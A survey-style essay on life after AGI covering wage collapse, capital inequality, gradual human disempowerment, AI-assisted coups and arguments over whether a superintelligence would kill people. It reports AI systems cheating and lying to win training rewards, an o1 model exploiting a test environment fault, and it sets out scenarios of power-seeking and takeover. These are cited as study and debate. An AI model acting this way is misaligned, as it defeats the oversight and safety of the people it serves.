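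Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". The people who kept such jobs would also not see their wages keep rising. The 50-cent limit applies here too, because employers would automate the work if a worker's wage exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

Even so, Restrepo proves that in his model total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as much as their predecessors did. In an efficient economy, this move could not raise total output, so the workers must already add at least that much where they are, and competition ensures that they are paid for it. The proof covers workers as a group, so people with particular skills could still lose heavily, especially if a software breakthrough suddenly let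 machines do the last task that only those people could do.

The proof is less reassuring than it sounds. It assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources, and Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy. "Before AGI" also means an economy without computing power or any other equipment, whereas today's workers owe much of their pay to the equipment they use. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall by 64 per cent, to exactly what workers could produce without machines, and this still satisfies Restrepo's guarantee.

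Restrepo also finds that labour's share of total income falls to zero, because computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. Pay can still rise as that share falls. If output grew a hundredfold and labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, total wages would rise by two-thirds. Workers would be richer than today, but they would own or earn almost nothing compared with the owners of the machines.

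### Hanson's economy of brain emulations

Robin Hanson, one of the researchers Emerj interviewed, has described an economy where labour is as easy to copy as software. In *The Age of Em*, the first human-level AIs are brain emulations, which he calls ems. They live mostly in virtual reality in a few hot, crowded cities, and most are temporary copies that disappear after a short task. Ems spend most of their time working, and their wages are close to their own subsistence level.

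Hanson told Gizmodo that competition would push the wage for each job down to the cost of the computer that runs an em, plus a share of the cost of training it and a little extra to attract competitors. The training share could be tiny, since a $1 million education shared by a million copies of an em would cost a dollar per copy. The wage would keep an em running but be far below what a human needs.

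Humans in this world are the rich capitalists Hanson described to Emerj, living on land, capital and machines. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), complained that only about 2 per cent of Hanson's book deals with them, and that Hanson frightens readers by saying they will earn nothing when he expects them to prosper. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan sums up Hanson's view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon thought growing populations made people richer, while Thomas Malthus thought they kept people poor.

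Whether a person prospers would depend on what they own. *The behavioral economics of strong AI* notes that anyone without capital in such an economy lives at subsistence. A human's wages might not cover even that, because an em, or copied brain, can survive on much less. Any AI that could do human work and was cheap to copy would have the same effect on wages, even without the virtual cities and copied brains of Hanson's scenario.

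### Employment in 2026

Employment data so far show little sign of any of this, and most executives report no effect on employment at their firms. *No Widespread Displacement…*, an August 2026 study by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues Chandar and Chen, did find that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

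Optimists and pessimists can both accept these findings. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so both would expect a healthy labour market in the early years. The gap among young workers doesn't show which side is right, since earlier technologies also closed off some occupations while others grew. All the data come from an economy where many tasks still require people, but the dispute is about what happens once machines can do those tasks alone.

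### Work that customers or laws reserve for people

Some customers may keep paying for a human even when a machine is cheaper and better. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, raises the possibility that the "relational sector" will stay scarce. In this kind of work, contact with a person is part of what the customer is buying, as it may be with a nurse or a live musician.

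Such work would not have to be a large part of the economy. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of income today and output grows tenfold. If people then spent 6 per cent of their income on human work, total wages would be as high as they are now. A moderate preference for human company could therefore support many jobs, as long as the people with that preference have money to spend.

Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI equivalent to a team of the world's best were available at any hour, or keep a sick child from a better diagnosis because it lacked "the human touch". The argument is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport, where people watch sprinters even though they know cars are faster. Still, it is hard to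 imagine billions of people earning a living as athletes, performers and companions.

The law could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough such jobs, wages could keep rising even after machines could do everything. But the jobs may not last. Human judges would be hard to defend if machines were demonstrably fairer, and people might not be able to tell a robot priest from a human one.

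A government could go further and slow automation across the whole economy. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would let automation follow the baseline AGI scenario for the first 14 years and then slow it, so that wages kept growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would forgo almost everything it could have produced. At that point it would be far cheaper to let the machines work and give people some of the proceeds.

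### Living on capital and transfers

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation would make wages collapse while living standards rose sharply, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. They published the essay on the blog of their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work and so has an interest in the conclusion. But Hanson expects much the same, and the arithmetic supports the conclusion, at least for people who have investments.

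Many people own little or no capital. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent own no shares. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the shares that American households hold in public companies, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Poorer families who do have wealth often hold much of it in their homes, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy and which billionaires wouldn't want to live in.

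Trammell and Patel expect the gap between rich and poor to keep widening after automation. Today, when the rich invest more, the extra machines make workers scarcer and raise their wages, which limits inequality. This limit disappears once machines can replace workers. The rich also tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because small investors can't buy into many young private companies. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 8, the first will be about six times as large as the second after a century.

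Brian Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) separates two claims in an essay Trammell co-wrote. The first is that labour's share of income will go to zero, and the second is that a progressive global tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Trammell qualified the second claim in a note added to the essay in January 2026, which explains that in a simple automated economy, a flat tax on consumption could fund equal payments to everyone without discouraging saving. Wealth would still become increasingly concentrated, but nobody would need to be poor.

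Preventing poverty is much easier than preventing inequality. If output per person grew tenfold, a government could give everyone today's average income using a tenth of it. At the 18 per cent growth in Korinek and Suh's model, output would take about 14 years to grow that much. But wages might collapse much sooner, after about three years in their aggressive scenario. Governments would then need to pay out a larger share of output to provide the same income, just as their revenue from taxes on wages disappeared.

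Governments would also have to tax capital, which can move abroad. Workers rarely emigrate to avoid a tax, but investors can easily build the next factory elsewhere. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If investments return 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all the proceeds into the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital after around a decade. If they return 100 per cent, it takes a year. Land can't move, but land and other natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of the world's income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

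Ownership could be spread more widely instead. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every child at birth. An owner has a stronger claim than someone whose benefits depend on a yearly vote. But as in the shareholders' country, both claims would be safe only while whoever ruled chose to honour them.

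People in poor countries would have the least to fall back on. For about 75 years, these countries have on average grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and putting underused labour to work with it. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once robots can do the same work anywhere, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. An American who lost her job could ask her own government for a share of the country's AI wealth, but a garment worker in Bangladesh would depend on foreign governments taxing their own companies for her benefit.

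## Would people still control governments, firms and culture?

People who live on dividends or public payments need others to keep paying them, so their livelihood depends on their influence over those in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose this influence step by step, without any AI system seizing power, and that perhaps nobody would stop the process. They expect it to end badly, since people who can no longer command resources or influence decisions may eventually be unable even to feed themselves.

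### Why institutions have needed people

Economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, though very imperfectly. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also can't function without people, which gives people influence even when nobody consults them. For example, a government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and at work, and a general who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs them to obey.

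This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every large society has had it. If machines did the work, people might keep their votes but would lose the influence that comes from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect that institutions would then drift away from what people want. They also point out that some institutions already profit from harming people, and that AI could help them do so more effectively.

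Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, because they vote and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. So people can do well without being economically useful. But pensioners live among taxpayers, judges and soldiers who are also human and mostly sympathise with them. History supports the claim that being needed has protected people, but it can't show whether votes would be enough if nobody were needed.

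### Why people would hand over decisions

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, describes how a company might give up control without meaning to. In his example, an AI system writes advertisements from detailed instructions, and at first staff check the results. After a year without mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so managers just ask for a new campaign. Later they give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A competitor that still checks everything has higher costs and reacts more slowly.

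Human supervision is worth paying for only while it sometimes improves the result. Hendrycks accepts that varied groups often make better decisions than individuals, but he thinks that once AI is better than people at every kind of thinking, adding people to the group would be like adding toddlers to a jury.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, objects that people need not lose out by handing decisions to AI. AI that faithfully served people could be more competent and less selfish than they are, and could give them more control over events. Someone with a loyal AI adviser could have it read every proposed law and challenge every unfair tax bill, and could ask it whether a new arrangement would leave her powerless in ten years. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

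David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that even a perfectly loyal AI would not protect its user from competition. For example, a factory owner's adviser might correctly warn her that she will go bankrupt unless she lets AI run the factory. If her competitors get the same good advice and everyone follows it, they all give up control they would have preferred to keep.

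The advisers might also help the owners negotiate an agreement to stop, and make it easier to check that everyone complied. But the agreement would have to include foreign competitors. Duvenaud also doubts that governments would allow citizens to have AI capable of organising an effective protest. Delegating to loyal AI therefore need not reduce people's influence, but competition could still force them to delegate more than they want.

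### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks thinks competition would also change what AI systems are like. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, because companies develop many versions, build new ones from old ones and copy those that succeed.

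Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning they will behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they have intentions. He compares an AI agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will tend to earn more for its owner.

Even a small advantage can make agents with the laxer rule the majority. Suppose one agent in a hundred has the rule, and in each generation companies copy such agents 20 per cent more often than the others. The lax agents will outnumber the others after 26 generations. That would take about 650 years for humans, but just over two years if companies released a new generation of AI every month.

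Lewontin's conditions imply that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. Hendrycks himself gives the example of web browsers, which meet the conditions and have become faster and more secure because users preferred those traits. People similarly turned wolves into dogs by keeping the friendlier animals. As long as people choose which AI systems to copy, selection should favour those that please buyers, though Hendrycks notes that a system can please them by only appearing useful.

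His argument is stronger when the buyer gains and someone else is harmed, as with the agent that breaks the law without getting caught. It would be stronger still if AI systems chose and built their own successors. Governments can change which systems succeed, since a large enough fine would cancel the lax agent's 20 per cent advantage. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could stop this kind of selection, though it would have to be unprecedented. So whether selection favours AI over humans depends largely on whether people still control their governments.

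### A state funded by AI companies

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare future governments with rentier states, which get their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens' work. Rulers of such states have little financial reason to invest in schools or courts. Drago and Laine fear that AI will give every government the same incentives, and that those incentives will last longer because AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out.

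In 2022, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If wages collapsed in a rich democracy and a few AI companies came to pay four-fifths of its taxes, closing a school would cost the government almost nothing in future revenue, but losing a data centre to another country would ruin its budget. The companies would therefore get a say in every important law without bribing anyone.

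The government then replaces most of its officials with AI, which handles claims faster and applies the rules more consistently. Citizens welcome this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox" in which decisions by AI seem most legitimate in fields too complex for people to check, because the system appears objective. Replacing officials also removes people who might have leaked a scandal or refused an unlawful order. Finally, the government replaces the police with machines, which cost less and never take bribes.

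Some years later, the government cuts the payments on which most citizens live. They can't strike, because nobody needs their work, and they pay too little tax for a tax revolt to matter. They can march, but the police won't change sides the way soldiers have in many revolutions. They can still vote the government out, but the new government would depend on the same companies for money. And if the old government refused to leave, it would still command the police.

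Real rentier states have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt.

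Norway is even more encouraging. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 for every citizen, and it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that two of its examples, Norway and the Congo, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. That objection is fair, but it applies less to Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which started out more alike.

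The oil states therefore show that a government can neglect people it doesn't need, but doesn't have to. But they may make the future look safer than it is. Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and Norwegians still do the country's work and staff its courts and police. The ruler of Oman had to consider what an angry population might do. The government of the imaginary democracy no longer needs its people in these ways and no longer has to consider their anger.

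### Would people resist?

The Czech researcher Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out society's reaction. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues assume uninterrupted technical progress and describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. They expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution, and they treat people almost as spectators.

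Jedlička notes that English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier protesters.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies. These differences make it less likely that people everywhere would gradually lose power in the same way. The mere expectation of a technological singularity might even cause an upheaval strong enough to redirect or stop AI development. He calls this a "social singularity".

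Jedlička's criticism seriously weakens the idea that people everywhere would lose influence without resisting, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and he concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

The best time to resist is early, when AI is mostly making life better and few people see a reason to object. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts. Citizens of the imaginary democracy have similar power when AI companies begin to dominate its budget, but very little once machines run the police.

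*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with such problems as they emerged. It guesses that these problems are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. People probably could respond if early harms were visible and reversible. But a rule that officials must be able to override a machine, though easy to pass while officials still hold their posts, would be much harder to restore after a generation without them.

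### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a loss of human control in one part of society would cause losses in the others. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* gives an example in which people lose income and so fund fewer independent newspapers, think tanks and universities. Governments then face less criticism and do less to restrain companies, which gain still more influence over what people read and watch.

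*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they bring to politics and business. It presents the effect of social media algorithms on elections and public trust as established, but researchers still disagree about how large that effect is. Duvenaud also worries that AI systems could increasingly produce culture for one another. Ideas might then spread because they suit machines, whether or not they benefit people.

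AI could also influence people through personal attachment. Jedlička describes an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not even speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Someone who grew up with such a companion might defend AI against any attempt to restrict it. Jedlička thinks others would rebel against machines that seemed to limit their freedom.

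The links between economy, state and culture can also work in people's favour. A popular film about a cruel automated welfare office could lead to a new law that changes how companies design their products. Kulveit and colleagues are right that these systems affect one another, but that alone doesn't show that a loss of human influence would spread faster than a recovery.

### Rule by machines or by a few people

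The power that citizens lose might pass to machines or to a few other people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three possibilities: a group of people uses AI to seize power, the world becomes too complex for anyone to understand and shape, or AI systems take power themselves. A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked at what point the effects described in the paper would disempower humanity as a whole, instead of concentrating power among fewer people.

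Researchers at Forethought have studied how a few people could use AI to carry out a coup. In the past, anyone who seized a country needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but a leader with an AI army would need only its obedience. The researchers describe three dangers. Leaders could openly make military and government AI systems loyal to themselves instead of the law. Developers could give these systems secret loyalties that inspectors would miss. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan and carry out a coup.

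The defences against this are fairly clear. Governments can require military AI to refuse illegal orders, have independent experts search it for hidden loyalties, and make sure no single group controls the best systems. These measures would do much less against gradual disempowerment, where nobody is plotting anything and each new system does what its owner asked.

For ordinary citizens, the two outcomes might feel the same at first. But a small ruling group would at least include people, who might care about their relatives, their reputation or their country. The group might not keep control, though. If several such groups competed, one that insisted on making its own decisions could fall behind one that left them to AI. The groups might end up like the British king, in whose name the government does many things he didn't decide. A group without competitors would not face this pressure and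 could rule for as long as its AI obeyed.

### Would property rights protect people?

Wiblin also raised with Duvenaud the objection that if people own all the AI, they receive the profits, so they don't become poorer. Ownership already works without owners understanding much about their companies. The LessWrong reader had very little idea what the companies he held shares in were doing, but thought they mostly acted in their shareholders' interests.

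People have often kept their property after losing political power. British aristocrats lost control of Parliament, but some of their families still own valuable parts of London. AI-run companies might also have reasons to keep the existing law. They would need it to enforce contracts with one another, and a state that took everything from human shareholders could do the same to the companies.

But a legal system can protect some people's property while allowing other people's to be taken. Henry VIII took the English monasteries' land within a few years, although they had held much of it for centuries. Settlers in North America had secure titles among themselves while their governments took land from the people already living there. In both cases the old owners could no longer defend their claims, and the new ones gained from the confiscation. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren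 Millidge, who has argued that owning capital won't prevent disempowerment.

Some legal scholars want to strengthen owners' position. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", human-owned companies through which AI agents would act. The owner would have a reason to stop an agent from spending the company's assets on goals the owner didn't share. The paper discusses the objection that A-corps might hasten gradual disempowerment by letting AI control a large part of the economy, and it suggests redistributing income to people who lose their jobs. But an owner can stop an agent only if she notices what it is doing, which gets harder as the business becomes more complicated.

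Even poorly protected property could provide a good living. If AI managers diverted 2 per cent of a fund to their own ends every year, the human owners would still have about 13 per cent of it after a century. In a fast-growing economy, that share could be worth far more than the original fund. Secure property would therefore be a good answer to the prediction that people end up destitute, but not to the prediction that they lose control, because the citizens of the shareholders' country own plenty without having any say in decisions.

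### Signs that people are losing influence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines meaningful human agency as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Under this definition, people don't have to supervise every action or understand every component. This standard is more useful than counting the decisions that machines make. A count would not show whether people had lost control, because people can delegate a task and still be able to take it back.

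Researchers can look for evidence of each part of this definition. If voters elect a party that promised to change how the government uses AI, researchers can check whether the change happens. They can also count how often people who appeal against an automated decision succeed. If the success rate falls, the machines might be making fewer mistakes, or the reviewers might have stopped looking for them. An auditor could find out which by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

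The ability to change arrangements is the easiest to lose without noticing. A tax office could test it by switching off its AI for a week each year and relying on its own staff or another supplier's system. If the office failed the test and the government did nothing, people would have lost some of their influence, even if every taxpayer was satisfied.

Kulveit and colleagues also recommend measuring human influence on the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from those of labour and capital. For the imaginary democracy, the obvious figure to track would be the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. A high share would be a warning, but citizens would not yet have lost control if their government could still pass a tax that those companies opposed.

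Some evidence already exists on how AI affects individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm, so companies that train AI to earn good ratings may make the problem worse. The paper also predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If such teams succeed while the AI supplies most of the judgment, important work could drift away from human values even though a person still formally approves it.

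None of these measures can show that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A government's failure to recover control by a particular date would not prove this, because it might succeed later. A determined attempt that failed would be stronger evidence, for example if a parliament voted to remove an AI system and found that no ministry could function without it.

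## Would a superintelligence let people live?

Gradual disempowerment could leave people alive and even comfortable. A superintelligence that seized control might not, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it would kill everyone. Both work at MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments soon take aggressive action. In the latest large survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10 per cent. The estimates differ partly because experts disagree about whether a machine that had no use for people would have any reason to spare them.

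### The argument for extinction

Much of the reasoning comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to the way companies build AI today. The argument doesn't require a machine that hates people. If an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends and cares nothing for us, Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, "we tend to die as a side effect". The argument has three premises:

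1. Companies create AI systems by training them, and training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.
3. People use resources that a machine could put to other uses, and they might interfere with it.

A superintelligence whose goals gave no weight to people would therefore have reasons to kill them and no reason to spare them. The argument also assumes that it could overcome every human defence. Most participants in the debate accept that a true superintelligence could do this, so they argue mainly about its goals and what it would gain by killing people.

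### Can training fix a machine's goals?

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its behaviour earns good scores, rather than by writing its goals into code. Different goals can produce the same behaviour. One assistant might report its mistakes because it is committed to honesty, and another because its trainers reward confessions. Nobody could tell the two apart until they faced a situation where lying would earn a better score than telling the truth.

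In the November lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) warns that current methods produce systems that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He helped invent one of the current methods, in which people rate an AI's answers, and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

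Bostrom disagrees with people who hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that killing everyone is wrong. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he writes that intelligence and motivation are "in a sense orthogonal", meaning that intelligence can be used to pursue almost any goal, just as a brilliant chemist can work on medicines or nerve gas.

*The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to the danger, goes further and claims that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. That may be true of all possible goals, but developers don't pick one at random. Most ways of arranging steel, glass and rubber don't make a car, yet factories routinely make cars. AI systems also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so training can build on human ideas of kindness and fairness. But while a manufacturer can try out a car on a test track, nobody can safely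 test what a superintelligence does when it really could take over.

Strange goals might also be safe enough in practice. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares them to the workings of image-recognition software, which is reliable enough for everyday use even though it misreads some doctored pictures that would fool no human. Even so, the paper calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on superhuman AI with alien drives to turn down power. The comparison also fails in one respect, because people might never get a chance to correct a takeover the way a company can correct a misread photograph.

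El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat our ignorance of how AI models work as proof of a threat. That ignorance is not evidence that a model has harmful goals, but it does stop developers from confirming that its goals are good. The claim that training is unreliable therefore seems well supported. Predicting extinction requires the stronger claim that the resulting goals would leave no room for people.

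### Would it seek power?

Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's term for the idea that very different goals call for the same means. A machine tasked with proving theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. The same would be true of a machine tasked with designing bridges.

But a machine might have modest goals, such as using only a few gigawatts of power or completing only today's work. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that companies would keep building more ambitious ones. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that the existence of a modest machine doesn't rule out an ambitious one, just as some people retire after their first million while others,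 like Elon Musk, keep going.

Yudkowsky also argues that training on hard problems produces persistence. In one security test he cites, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a second fault, started the program itself and made it output the text. Yudkowsky compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn without feeling anything.

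Both examples show persistence within a task. Stockfish has played far better than any human for years and has never tried to acquire more computers or stop anyone from closing the program, because it calculates only what happens on the board. A system that plans in the real world could consider such actions, but whether it took them would depend on its goals and the limits on what it could do. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat power-seeking as conditional and reject the idea that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

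The premise is most convincing for a system that pursues an open-ended goal over a long period with little supervision. Companies want to build systems close to this, since they advertise AI that will cure cancer and ageing. Still, an ambitious system would have to deal with other AI systems as well as people, and it might do better by bargaining than by fighting until it was much stronger than all of them. The length of that period would depend heavily on how fast AI improved itself.

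### Would people be in the way?

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives two reasons for a machine to remove people, the first of which is to get resources. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning the life on a square metre of the Earth yields about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls there in a day. A machine could also surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze the Earth even if the machine never touched a human.

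His other reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever while they tried to evade the surveillance.

Christiano replied below the essay that he thinks a very powerful AI could almost eliminate the danger from humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter calculated that even several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with a human body. Security is therefore a good reason for a weak AI to kill people, but not for one that has already taken control.

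Trade probably wouldn't save people either. Comparative advantage guarantees neither a living wage nor survival, because the land and sunlight that support a person may be worth more than anything the person can produce. Yudkowsky notes that Europeans who reached America could have traded peacefully with the people already there, but often valued the land more than the trade. Soares adds that a capable enough machine could take people apart and build better trading partners from the material.

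Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humans live in widely scattered places and very different conditions, and that some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. An argument for extinction has to explain why every attempt at intervention, survival and recovery would fail. A Dyson sphere or industry that made the planet too hot to live on would be enough to explain it. An engineered virus or a war might leave survivors, unless the machines kept hunting them.

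### The price of sparing the Earth

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that people have nothing to fear, because the solar system is so large that a superintelligence wouldn't need the Earth. A machine that enclosed the Sun but left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would lose less than one two-billionth of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take a tiny fraction of its resources. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, and the same fraction of that is $77. Arnault could easily send $77 to any stranger who asked, but he would do so only if he wanted to.

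Yudkowsky is clearly right on this narrow point. He also observes that if a machine's goals included keeping people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes far more light, but the Earth already receives enough.

Christiano accepts that an AI would have to be willing to give up some resources to spare people, but thinks it might well be willing to give up a little. He estimates the loss at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. Most of that comes from delay, since keeping the Earth habitable might slow the machines' expansion by about a month. With a loss this small, even a tiny preference for human survival would be enough for the AI to spare people.

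He compares this with what people spend. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and humanity spends much more than that on protecting nature and honouring gods that most people don't believe in. On the same scale, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would be like humanity giving up about $45,000 a year. A machine trained on human writing and rewarded for being considerate might pick up a little of the same concern. It might also spare people for strategic reasons, such as the chance of later meeting another civilisation that would reward it for doing so.

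Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a little concern would be enough to keep people alive. On their book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that the machine would have to care about people "in precisely the right way". If it valued something that people merely resemble, it could probably make something that suited it better. Humans have done something similar on a smaller scale with dogs, breeding wolves into pugs, which they are fond of but which can barely breathe.

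What people have done to other species supports both sides. Fur hunters who needed meat wiped out Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, within thirty years of its discovery in 1741. Rich countries now spend millions to save a single species. People have been kindest to animals when kindness required little sacrifice, which fits Christiano's argument, but his evidence comes from only one intelligent species. Nobody knows whether training an AI would produce the same slight kindness that evolution produced in people.

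Redwood Research studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. Its *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if AI took over, there would be a 25 per cent chance of human extinction, and on average about half of all people would die. It gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 per cent.

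One reader of the notes thought the chance of slight concern for people was at most 10 or 15 per cent. Using 12.5 per cent instead of 85 lowers the result from 68 per cent to 10, which changes the expectation from people probably living to probably not. No experiment on today's systems can show which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Killing people for other reasons

Christiano thinks sparing people would take few resources, but he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent. He considers plain indifference a less likely cause than three others. AI systems at war with one another might seize everything they could, because a lead of a few days could decide which of them wins most of the resources. A relatively weak AI might kill people during a takeover because it had no gentler way to stop them from resisting. Or an AI might have a goal that conflicts with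 human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

In each case, sparing people would require a sacrifice much larger than a billionth. A delay of a few days matters little to a machine with no rivals, but could mean defeat for one at war. Soares expects such wars to be short or not to happen at all, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead. If he is right, competition is less of a danger, and people's survival depends more on whether the winner cares about them.

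Redwood Research's notes add that a machine with a slight motive to spare people might never act on it. People and organisations routinely neglect minor goals unrelated to their main business, even when those goals would take little effort, and a machine could do the same even if it were extremely good at engineering.

### What survival would amount to

Machines with a motive just strong enough to keep people alive might not preserve the Earth or human bodies. According to Redwood Research's notes, preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the machines' eventual resources. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in shelters would take less, and scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs would take the least, perhaps a trillionth. Someone who had agreed to be scanned might regard it as survival, but the notes count it as death if the person would have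 objected.

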